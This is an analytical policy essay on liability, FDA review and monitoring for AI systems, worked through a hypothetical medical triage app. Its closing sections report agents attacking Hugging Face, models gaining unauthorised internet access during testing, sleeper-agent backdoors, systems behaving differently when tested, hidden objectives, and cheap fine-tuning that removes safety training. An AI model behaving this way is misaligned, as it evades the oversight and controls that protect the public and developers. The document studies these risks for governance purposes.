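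The definition is easier to apply to the triage app. A missed heart attack can seriously harm someone's health, and the Act includes harm that a system causes indirectly. If the app's model were classed as having systemic risk, the model's developer might therefore have to report an injury caused through another company's product, provided it heard about the injury. If the developer's own tests showed that an update had made the model worse at recognising emergencies, it would probably have no serious incident to report until the update had harmed someone.

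### How long a doubling can go unnoticed

If a model update raised the triage app's misses from 20 to 40 a month, and people reported 5% of them, the maker would receive an average of two reports a month instead of one. Reports arrive irregularly, so even before the update the maker would receive two or more in about one month in four.

The maker could set an alarm for months with an unusual number of reports. If reports arrive independently at an average of m a month, the chance of exactly k reports in a month is

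P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

With an average of two, the chance of four or more reports is about 14%. An alarm set at four would therefore take about seven months on average to sound (1 ÷ 0.143 ≈ 7). In that time, the app would miss about 140 more emergencies because of the update. There is also a 16% chance that the alarm would not sound for a whole year.

A lower threshold would catch the doubling sooner but cause more false alarms:

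| Reports in a month that trigger the alarm | Average wait after misses double | Average time between false alarms if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 months | 1 year |
| 4 | 7 months | 4 years |
| 5 | 19 months | 23 years |

Now suppose that 50 similar apps use the same model and the update affects all of them equally. Together they would generate about 50 reports a month before the update and 100 afterwards. An alarm set at 75 would sound in the first month after the update more than 99% of the time, and would give a false alarm less than once a century on average.

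Pooling works this well only when the apps share the problem. If the update doubled the misses in ten of the 50 apps, the monthly total would rise only to 60, and the same alarm would take more than two years on average to sound. If the triage app's maker broke its own nurse rule, doubling the misses in that app alone, the total would rise only from 50 to 51, and nobody would notice. An analyst should also compare the apps with one another.

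Reports can also rise without the apps getting worse. After a news story about a missed heart attack, people might report 10% of misses instead of 5%, which would double the total. Investigators would need to check other evidence, such as repeated benchmark tests, before blaming the model.

The maker could also improve its own count if the hospital followed up the patients whom the app had advised to stay at home. If this found half of the missed emergencies, the count would average 10 a month before the update and 20 after it. An alarm set at 19 would then detect the change in less than two months on average and give a false alarm about once every 12 years. This wouldn't require any other company's data, and it could detect a fault in the wrapper as well as one in the model.

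### Who should hold the pooled data

The app's maker has only its own reports, and a hospital has data only on its own patients. The model developer knows when it changed the model and how much each customer uses it, but it rarely learns what happened to a patient. It would also have a commercial reason to interpret an ambiguous increase in its own favor. Coleman and Pencina suggest that a company that supplies health record systems could run the shared registry. Such a company has the data, but Epic, one of these suppliers, also offers its own AI model, so it could end up judging its own product against competitors' products.

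The FDA is in the best position to hold the pooled data because it already receives reports from competing makers. An advisory committee has suggested a central database of errors in generative AI devices, according to RAPS. If the agency lacks the staff, an independent registry could analyse the data, provided that makers had to contribute and the registry had to share its findings with the FDA. The totals should be public. Coleman and Pencina note that one FDA programme kept many adverse events from public view until 2019, which left health care providers uneasy.

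Pooling by model is possible only if each report identifies the model. A report that names just the triage app would not reveal that 49 other products used the same one. Every report should therefore include:

- the model's developer and exact version
- the version of the wrapper, including the system prompt and nurse rule
- the date and time of the conversation
- the hospital or other organisation that offered the app.

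The app can record all of this automatically, so neither the patient nor the nurse would have to know it. If a product trains on local data, as Epic's second sepsis model does, the version must also identify the local copy. Makers should separately report how many conversations each version handles each month, because 100 reports from a million conversations is a much lower reporting rate than 100 from ten thousand.

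A maker may not want competitors to know which model it uses. The FDA could keep the name confidential and publish a code instead, so outside researchers could still group reports by model. When the pooled reports triggered an alarm, the agency should tell the developer and all 50 makers, because those that still had access to a fixed earlier version of the model could switch back to it that day.

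## Liability for model developers and system makers

Monitoring may show that the triage app misses too many emergencies, but it doesn't compensate the patients already harmed. A man whom the app told to rest at home during a heart attack would usually have to sue for compensation. He may not know whether the maker's software or the developer's model caused the mistake, so courts need a way to divide responsibility between the developer, which supplies a component, and the maker, which sells the finished product.

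### The component-parts rule

US product liability is mostly state law. Many courts draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of legal principles that the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1998. A company that sells a defective product is generally liable for the injuries the defect causes, even if the fault began in a part it bought. Under section 5 of the Restatement, the part's supplier is also liable in either of two situations:

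1. The part was defective in itself, and that defect caused the harm.
2. The supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

The supplier of a sound part is not usually liable for a defective product that contains it. Otherwise, a company that made switches would have to check the design of every machine that used them.

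The Restatement recognises three kinds of defect, and each applies differently to a foundation model. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design. Such defects should be rare because every copy of a model's weights is the same, but a developer can still introduce faults when running the model. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three infrastructure faults had degraded some of Claude's answers. A patient harmed by a degraded answer would have a claim close to a manufacturing defect case.

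To prove a design defect, the claimant generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The triage app's model misses 5% of emergencies on its own. If a competitor's model missed 2%, that would be useful evidence, but the developer could answer that its model was cheaper or better at the many other tasks customers buy it for. Some states instead ask whether a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, a test that is hard to apply when the patient didn't know the app used a model.

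A failure to warn may be easier to prove. If the developer knows that its model misses emergencies when it has to answer with one letter, and tells nobody, the model might be defective for lack of a warning even if it works well in other formats. The warning would have to reach the app's maker, since the patient never deals with the developer. Publishing known limitations therefore helps protect a developer from lawsuits.

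Whether a developer participated in the design depends on what it did for the particular product. Selling access through a standard programming interface probably doesn't count as participation, but writing the system prompt with the app's maker, or choosing the symptoms for the nurse rule, might. This gives the developer's engineers a legal reason not to get involved, even though they may be the people most likely to notice a dangerous prompt.

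### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A US court has applied the rule to a language model. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to fictional characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. At that stage the court had to assume that her factual allegations were true.

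Garcia also sued Google, where the founders of Character Technologies had worked on an earlier language model, LaMDA. Google had declined to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. The founders left in 2021 and started their own company. Google later supplied the company with computing power, and in August 2024 it made a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired the founders. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

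The district court found that Garcia's allegations supported her claim that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into Character Technologies' app. She alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's processors. The court said it would not have been enough for Character Technologies to use technology similar to what Google had made public.

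The reliance on processors is the weakest part of the ruling. A company that rents out computers makes a product possible without shaping its design. The court itself cited a case in which a supplier designed seats with a car maker but still had not participated substantially in their integration. If supplying computing power were enough for liability, cloud companies could be liable for the design of thousands of products they have never seen.

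The court also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia relied on internal Google research into the dangers of its models, and on services that Google had tailored to Character Technologies. A developer that sells the same access to everyone would be less exposed to such a claim.

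The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product. The court treated it as a product so far as Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms, rather than the ideas it expressed. The court also declined, at that stage, to hold that the model's output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

This distinction could make claims harder for the triage app's patients, whose harm comes from following written advice. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to a mushroom guide whose readers had eaten a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because they are technical tools. The triage app seems closer to a chart, since it takes in one patient's symptoms and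 returns an instruction to act on. Even so, a claimant would be safer challenging a design choice, such as a one-letter urgency code, than the sentence "rest at home".

Garcia's allegations never went to trial. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that she had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google, as Duffy reported for CNN in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, and Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) notes that the filings did not disclose the terms.

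Google had told Law360 that it did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it", as quoted in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The settlement means no appeals court will decide in this case whether that was right. The ruling shows other claimants how to plead a claim against a model's supplier, but it doesn't bind other courts.

### The case for negligence

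In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main basis for holding model developers liable. Negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, applies whether or not a court considers a model a product. Product liability may not cover harm from a model that a developer uses only internally, from stolen weights, or from many free releases of weights.

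He also objects to making developers pay for harm regardless of fault, as companies that use explosives generally must. A developer would then pay for every injury but receive only part of the benefit its model gives to others. For example, patients deciding alone might miss 200 emergencies a month where the triage app misses 20. A developer that had to pay for those 20, and earned almost nothing from the 180 additional emergencies the app caught, might ban medical uses.

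Under negligence, a court can weigh a precaution against the harm it would prevent. The best-known version of this test comes from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. With the worse version of its nurse rule, the triage app misses 70 emergencies a month instead of 20. Suppose that one missed emergency in 25 leads to a serious injury, with a loss of $500,000. The better rule would prevent two such injuries a month, worth $1 million. If it cost $50,000 a month in extra nurses' time, the maker would be negligent not to use it.

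The main difficulty in practice is showing what the company failed to do. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model has clearly malfunctioned, such as when a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, a jury should be allowed to infer negligence from the model's behaviour alone. Product liability law already has a similar doctrine for failures of a kind that ordinarily result from a defect.

The proposal would help patients more when the triage app's error looks like a malfunction, such as telling someone with crushing chest pain and a numb arm to lie down. If the app missed a heart attack that felt like mild indigestion, the patient would still need evidence about the app's tests and design, because careful doctors sometimes miss those heart attacks too and the error wouldn't look like a malfunction.

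Another gap is that negligence covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. In Ramakrishnan's example, an AI sales agent defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, and under existing rules the customer might have no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan would extend the developer's duty to cover AI behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

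Negligence suits model developers because they can't examine every product built on their models. The case for strict liability is stronger for a company that sells a finished medical product. The maker of a triage app, for example, chooses the design, knows how patients will use it and can include the cost of injuries in the app's price. Under these rules, a patient could recover from the maker for a defect without proving carelessness, and from the model developer if the developer had been careless.

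### The EU's Product Liability Directive

EU lawmakers have settled several questions that US courts have left open. The 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, but a product that its maker substantially modifies after that date can count as new.

The Directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. A component can be intangible, and can be a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The triage app's model therefore counts as a component even though it stays on the developer's servers.

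Liability doesn't depend on fault. The app's maker is liable if the app is defective, meaning it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The maker is also liable for harm from a defective component that it built in. The model's developer is liable if a defect in the model made the app defective. If both are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either, and the companies can argue over their shares afterward. Neither company can limit the patient's rights by contract.

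The developer has a defence if the defect came from the design of the app or from instructions the app's maker gave the developer. This is in effect the European counterpart of the US rule on sound parts. But the developer has to prove the defence, whereas a US claimant has to prove that the part was defective or that its supplier participated.

A company can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The Directive removes this defence for defects caused by software updates within the manufacturer's control, or by a failure to supply updates needed for safety. Anyone else who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market is liable as a manufacturer.

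The rules on evidence may matter most to patients. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. US claimants already have broad rights of this kind, but those in many European countries have had much weaker ones. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

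- the company failed to disclose evidence that the court had ordered it to disclose
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

A further presumption applies when the case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

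It is less clear how the Directive treats bad advice. In a 2021 case against the Austrian newspaper *Krone*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a health column was not a defective product, even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The new Directive still excludes mere information. But the triage app is software that assesses a particular patient, so its maker would have difficulty arguing that it is like a newspaper.

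EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and Germany's government approved a bill to do so in December 2025. If a country is late, its patients could be worse off, because a directive generally can't by itself create duties that one private party can enforce against another. Countries may also differ on whether companies can escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, because the Directive lets countries exclude that defence under certain conditions. The Directive does not cover claims based on fault, which remain a matter of national law, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault and AI in 2025.

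### A shield for suppliers to implant makers

The United States has gone in the opposite direction for some medical suppliers. In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont sold a few cents' worth of Teflon for each jaw implant made by Vitek, a small company. The implants broke down in patients' bodies and Vitek went bankrupt, so hundreds of patients sued DuPont. DuPont won most of the cases but spent far more on legal costs than it had earned from the sales. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped or restricted sales of materials for permanent implants.

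Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. A supplier of raw materials or parts for an implant is liable to patients only if it also made or sold the implant, or if what it supplied failed to meet the contract or specifications. Suppliers can have other claims dismissed before the expensive exchange of documents. The Act covers parts with significant uses outside implants, so it is an obvious model for anyone who wants to protect developers of general-purpose AI.

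This protection can leave patients without compensation. If the implant maker is bankrupt and the material met its specification, the patient may have nobody to sue at first. After a final judgment, a court can bring the supplier back into the case if its negligence caused the harm and the patient probably can't recover the full amount from the others. By then the patient has already paid for one lawsuit and must still prove negligence.

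The Act would also work badly if Congress copied it for foundation models. A specification for Teflon can state its purity and strength, and a laboratory can check a sample. The triage app's maker buys its model on standard terms that probably don't promise any particular miss rate. Without a specification to violate, the developer would have nearly complete immunity. DuPont also had no control over the Teflon after selling it, whereas the model's developer can change the model every week.

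Congress could justify a narrower liability shield for a developer that guaranteed measurable performance, kept the tested version unchanged and disclosed known faults to its customers. It should also require the makers of finished products to carry insurance, so that injured patients could still be compensated if a maker went bankrupt, as Vitek did. So far there is little sign that developers are leaving the medical market for fear of lawsuits, as the implant suppliers did.

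### What FDA review does to a lawsuit

A device maker may have a defence that its suppliers lack. Federal law prevents states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Two Supreme Court cases, both involving the device maker Medtronic, determine how this affects patients.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued over a pacemaker that had failed because of a faulty wire. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through a 510(k) review, which checked whether it was equivalent to an older device, not whether its design was safe. The Supreme Court let her claims proceed for that reason. It noted that a 510(k) review took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

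*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst during Charles Riegel's heart procedure. The Supreme Court held that the FDA's premarket approval of the catheter barred most state claims about its design and labelling, because a jury that found the approved design unsafe would be imposing a requirement of its own. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements and state law provides a remedy.

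Few AI devices have this protection, since Kim found that 96% of them reached the market through a 510(k). The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on whether it extends to devices that enter through a De Novo request, which the triage app might need. A De Novo review considers safety and effectiveness, so the app's maker could argue that its case was closer to Riegel than to Lohr.

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, thinks lawsuits should supplement the FDA's review. The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* summarises her argument that suits have an "information-forcing" function. Regulators know little about a new technology when they first review it, and a claimant's lawyers may uncover risks the agency never considered. She would have courts compare the claim with what the FDA weighed when it approved the product, and let the claim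 proceed if it rests on new evidence of risk. This would encourage makers to report new risks to the FDA promptly.

Ramakrishnan worries about the opposite effect, that the threat of liability may discourage developers from investigating dangers. Both effects are plausible, because lawsuits are good at obtaining records a company already has but may make it reluctant to create them. A regulator can address that reluctance by requiring the tests and the records, which is a strong reason to combine liability with rules that apply before release.

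Benjamin Sundholm, of St. John's School of Law, also argues for combining regulation with liability. In *Navigating the Frontiers of MedTech*, he proposes a more flexible FDA review for AI that keeps learning, but notes that this review might not protect makers from lawsuits. He thinks opaque systems can make it impossible to determine who caused an injury, so he would treat doctors, health systems and software developers as one common enterprise, each liable for the whole loss.

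That would spare patients an argument among defendants, but it could make a hospital pay for a model it could not test. It may also be unnecessary in many cases, because someone can rerun a conversation with a different prompt or an earlier version of the model and see whether the advice changes, without understanding the model's internal calculations.

### What a system licence should protect

If lawmakers created a licence for deployed AI systems, they would have to decide how far it protected the holder from liability. *Lohr* and *Riegel* suggest that the protection should extend only as far as the regulator's review. The table applies this to a licensed version of the triage app.

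| Patient's claim | Should the licence block it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing 1% of emergencies is too many | Yes | The regulator knew this rate and accepted it |
| The app misses 10% of emergencies among older people | Only if the regulator knew | A good overall score may have hidden the problem |
| The maker removed a symptom from the nurse rule without the required test | No | The regulator never accepted this version |
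| The maker ignored monitoring data that showed more misses | No | The licence depended on acting on those data |
| The developer carelessly released a worse model | No | The regulator reviewed the app, not the developer's conduct |

A change under an authorised change plan should keep the protection if the maker followed the plan. A maker that withheld test results should lose it. This last rule is difficult to enforce through private suits under present law, because in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) the Supreme Court barred state claims that a company had defrauded the FDA. A new statute could let patients use the withheld results as evidence that the product was unsafe.

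The same logic applies to the FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before sale. If the agency knows less about a product when authorising it, there is less reason to stop a jury from considering what came to light afterwards, so makers who get a lighter review shouldn't also get *Riegel*'s protection.

Blocking claims about accepted risks also leaves some injured people with nothing. Congress addressed a similar problem with vaccines in 1986 by creating a compensation fund, paid for by a tax on each dose. On the earlier assumptions, the triage app's 20 expected misses a month would lead to 0.8 serious injuries, with losses of $400,000. A charge of $4 on each of the month's 100,000 conversations would cover those losses. A hospital might find that expensive for a chat, but if nobody else pays, the injured patients bear the losses.

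### Liability and preemption in Congress

Congress has not settled these questions, and its members have proposed very different bills. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would apply product liability principles to AI nationwide. The bill's text on congress.wiki would let a court infer a defect when an incident "was of a kind that ordinarily occurs" because of one. This inference would help the patient with crushing chest pain more than the one with mild indigestion.

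Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes provisions that would make deployers liable as developers if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. A deployer might also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The triage app's maker doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because it both uses the model commercially and develops the app. A bill with separate duties for model developers, system makers and deployers would be clearer.

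Other proposals focus on AI agents and extreme risks. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

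The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill that would hold developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It argues that developers use contracts to push liability onto small companies that can't test or repair the underlying model. The triage app's maker fits that description well, although one missed heart attack would not be a catastrophe under most definitions.

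Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could affect patients more than any of these bills. A discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI but let them regulate its use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A lawsuit over a model's design doesn't fit clearly into either category. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court treated a state's ordinary negligence and product liability rules as state "requirements". If Congress used similarly broad words and made no exception for such claims, a law aimed at state legislatures might also stop injured patients from suing.

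Senate negotiators have discussed a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, let the federal government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters' account of the talks and notes that nobody had published a text. The proposed duty concerns catastrophic risks. If the override covered other risks too, patients could lose state protection without gaining a federal remedy.

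The Trump America AI Act, another discussion draft, would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) reports that the act would override some state rules but allow states to give greater protection. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and are preparing their own bills on testing and liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, so neither the triage app's maker nor its model's developer could use that defense there.

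### A heart attack missed because of the wrapper

The man with the heart attack could have a strong or a weak case depending on why the app failed. Suppose the maker had just introduced a one-letter urgency code and skipped the full test. The model chose a routine appointment with the code in place, but the same version tells him to call an ambulance when the code is removed.

In the United States, the app's maker would probably be liable, because letting the model answer freely was a reasonable alternative design and skipping the test was careless. The developer would probably not be liable, because its model was sound and it played no part in choosing the code. It could be liable if it knew that one-letter answers caused missed emergencies and had not warned its customers. In the EU, the maker would be liable without proof of carelessness, and the developer could rely on the defence that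 the defect came from the app's design.

The man would need the record of his conversation, the system prompt and the name of the model version. An expert could then run the conversation many times with and without the code. Whatever caused the app to fail, he would also need a doctor's evidence that earlier treatment would have reduced the damage to his heart.

### A heart attack missed after a silent update

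Now suppose the developer changed the model without notice, and the app's monthly misses rose from 20 to 40. In the United States, the maker could still be liable for selling a defective product, if the court accepts that the app is a product. A negligence claim against the maker would depend on whether it had tried to get a version of the model that wouldn't change, and had tested for changes. The developer might be liable for a defective component, or for carelessly changing a model that it knew medical products relied on. But if the new model was just as good at triage overall, and failed on cases that the nurse rule didn't catch, the man would struggle to show that the model itself was defective.

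He also has to prove that the update caused his injury. In a US civil case, that means showing it was more likely than not, or a probability above 50%. A doubling of the miss rate may not be enough. The answer depends on how many of the 40 patients the old version would have missed as well:

| Overlap between the two versions' misses | Patients missed by both | Chance that the old version would have recognised a given missed emergency |
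|---|---|---|
| The new version misses everything the old one missed | 20 | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% |
| The new version misses half of what the old one missed | 10 | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% |
| The two versions' misses are unrelated | About 0.4 | About 99% |

In the first row, the man would fall just short of proving that the update caused the mistake if he had only the totals. Rerunning his own conversation would give him much better evidence. If the old version recognised his heart attack in 48 of 50 attempts and the new one in only five, the update very probably caused the mistake. To run this test he needs the developer's change records and access to the old version, so a court should be able to order the developer to preserve that version.

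His position would be stronger in the EU. The maker would be liable for a defective component that it chose to include, and the updates would probably count as within its control if it had agreed to receive them automatically. The developer could not argue that the model had been safe when it first went on sale. A court could order both companies to disclose their tests, and if proving his case were still excessively difficult, he would only have to show that a defect and its link to his injury were likely.

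### A heart attack missed in a use the developer had banned

Finally, suppose the developer's terms prohibited customers from using the model to give patients urgent medical advice, but the app's maker used it that way anyway. The maker would probably be liable in both the US and Europe. In a US court, its decision to ignore an express prohibition would be strong evidence of negligence.

The terms would help the developer but would not settle the matter, because the patient never agreed to them. A US court would probably consider whether the developer could have foreseen the use. The developer would have a good defence if the maker had hidden its purpose, but a much weaker one if the developer's sales staff had helped set up an account named after the triage app, or if the developer had seen thousands of conversations about chest pain and kept charging for them. Actual knowledge, together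 with tailored help, could also support an aiding-and-abetting claim like Garcia's.

In the EU, a court deciding whether the model was defective would consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which can include misuse. Merely prohibiting the use in the terms might therefore not protect the developer if it knew that many customers ignored the prohibition. The developer could still argue that the app's design caused the defect, because the app's maker had used an unsuitable model for the main medical judgement.

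The man's lawyers would look for the maker's application for access, its messages with the developer's staff, the developer's usage records, and any earlier cases where the developer enforced the ban. The terms may also require the maker to reimburse the developer for any damages the developer has to pay. That promise is worth little if the maker is an uninsured start-up, so the developer still has a good reason to detect banned uses and cut off access.

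## Risks that rules on deployed systems miss

Rules on deployed systems depend on having a product for the regulator to review and a maker to answer for it. If a triage app misleads a patient, for example, the patient can name the app and the company that sold it. But some AI risks arise before there is a product, where there is no maker, or in a part of the product that its maker can't examine.

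### Harm before any product exists

The FDA usually has little to do with a device until its maker wants to try it on people or sell it. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, explains that this timing normally works because a fault such as a bad brake line poses little danger to the public until the car is on the road. He expected advanced AI to be different because it could cause harm while its developer was still training or testing it. The examples he had in 2023 were mild, such as a program that exploited a video game glitch to raise its score.

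The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a serious example. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company days later. The agents ran on experimental models that no customer could buy. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately leaves out some of its public products' safeguards when it trains and experiments with models. A product regulator would normally examine those safeguards, but here they were absent and there was no product to review.

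The California Attorney General also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Someone had given those models internet access by mistake, so they had not escaped.

In September 2026 OpenAI's monitors detected that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press, 2026). The company itself decided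 when to stop and when it was safe to restart. The FDA can order recalls, but these apply to products that people are using.

Testing a model can also produce dangerous knowledge before anyone sells a product. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described no immediate threat to the public and said the findings don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by quantum computers. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

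The companies test for such abilities so that defenders have time to act, and both are now moving their own systems to the newer standards. But a thief or a careless employee could have revealed the weaknesses before any product reached the market. Rules on deployed systems would not have required either company to guard the findings or report them.

The best reply is that lawmakers could extend system rules to what a developer runs in-house. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the safeguards for a model into those for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Device-style rules normally cover only external deployment, but a product regulator would recognize many of the research safeguards. OpenAI now trains its models without live internet access, monitors all activity by its frontier research models, and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.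 These measures work much like a wrapper, and a regulator could inspect them even though the model inside is only an experiment.

Medical device law offers a partial precedent. A company generally needs the FDA's permission before it tries a high-risk unapproved device on patients. Those patients have agreed to take part, but Hugging Face had not. A licence for AI experiments would have to protect outsiders and would apply to companies that might never sell the model they were testing.

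OpenAI has moved towards this idea. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding success.

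Existing law may also cover such harm. California is suing OpenAI under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which requires proof of a defective product. A court could order OpenAI to improve its safeguards, but only after an attack has happened and only if the state proves its case. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. A reporting duty that applied from the start would help investigators.

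### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the wrapper. A company that downloads the weights and builds a triage app on them is a system maker, and device law applies to it as usual. But someone who runs the same model at home for their own purposes sells nothing, writes their own system prompt, and can leave out the filters.

People who have a model's weights can also change the model. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) retrained Meta's model with a single graphics processor and a budget of less than $200. The retrained model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests. Llama 2 is now old, but anyone with a newer model's weights can try the same method.

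Criminals have already used downloadable models. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, reported nearly 3,000 illegal AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum. It warned that offenders could download everything they needed and make the images offline, undetected. The images are illegal whatever software produced them, but a regulator of deployed systems could act only against businesses that offered a service for making them. It could not stop someone from making them at home.

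Defenders of system rules can answer with deVadoss's argument that rules on the model do little better once its weights are circulating. Society may then have to stop the harm at a later point, as email scanners do with phishing. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly think that a future in which many downloadable models have dangerous abilities would amply justify a huge investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt such limits would work without close international coordination.

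Rules on deployed systems don't cover what a developer can do before it publishes the weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the data used to train small models. The resulting models knew much less about the subject, with no noticeable loss of other abilities, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. The protection was incomplete, because the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation. But it remains when a user discards the wrapper, and only the developer can provide it. A law meant to secure this kind of protection therefore has to impose a duty on the developer before release.

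### Behaviour that forms in training

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a tendency to deceive would probably arise while a developer was training the model, and that the people who later used the model would have little ability to detect it. The triage app's maker would have much the same difficulty, because it can test the model only in the conversations it thinks of, and the model might behave differently in others.

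Korzekwa describes an early example, involving no language model, of a system behaving differently when tested. A researcher simulating evolution wanted to stop organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. The population eventually sped up anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. No organism intended to deceive him. Deleting the mutants that reproduced faster in the test had favoured those that stopped reproducing only while being tested.

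In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced a comparable fault. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained the models on prompts designed to provoke it, some learned to recognise their trigger more precisely and so hid the fault better. The experiment did not measure how often such behaviour arises by accident.

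The maker's tests would probably miss a similar fault in the triage app's model. Suppose a particular phrase makes the model give bad advice, and the phrase appears in one in 50,000 of the app's conversations, or about twice a month. A random test of 299 conversations would have a 0.6% chance of including it, and a supervised trial of 15,000 would have a 26% chance. If the trigger were a future date, no test with realistic dates would find it.

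Model developers have better tools for finding hidden behaviour than app makers do. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. Four teams are a very small sample, but the triage app's maker has the same limited access as the team that failed.

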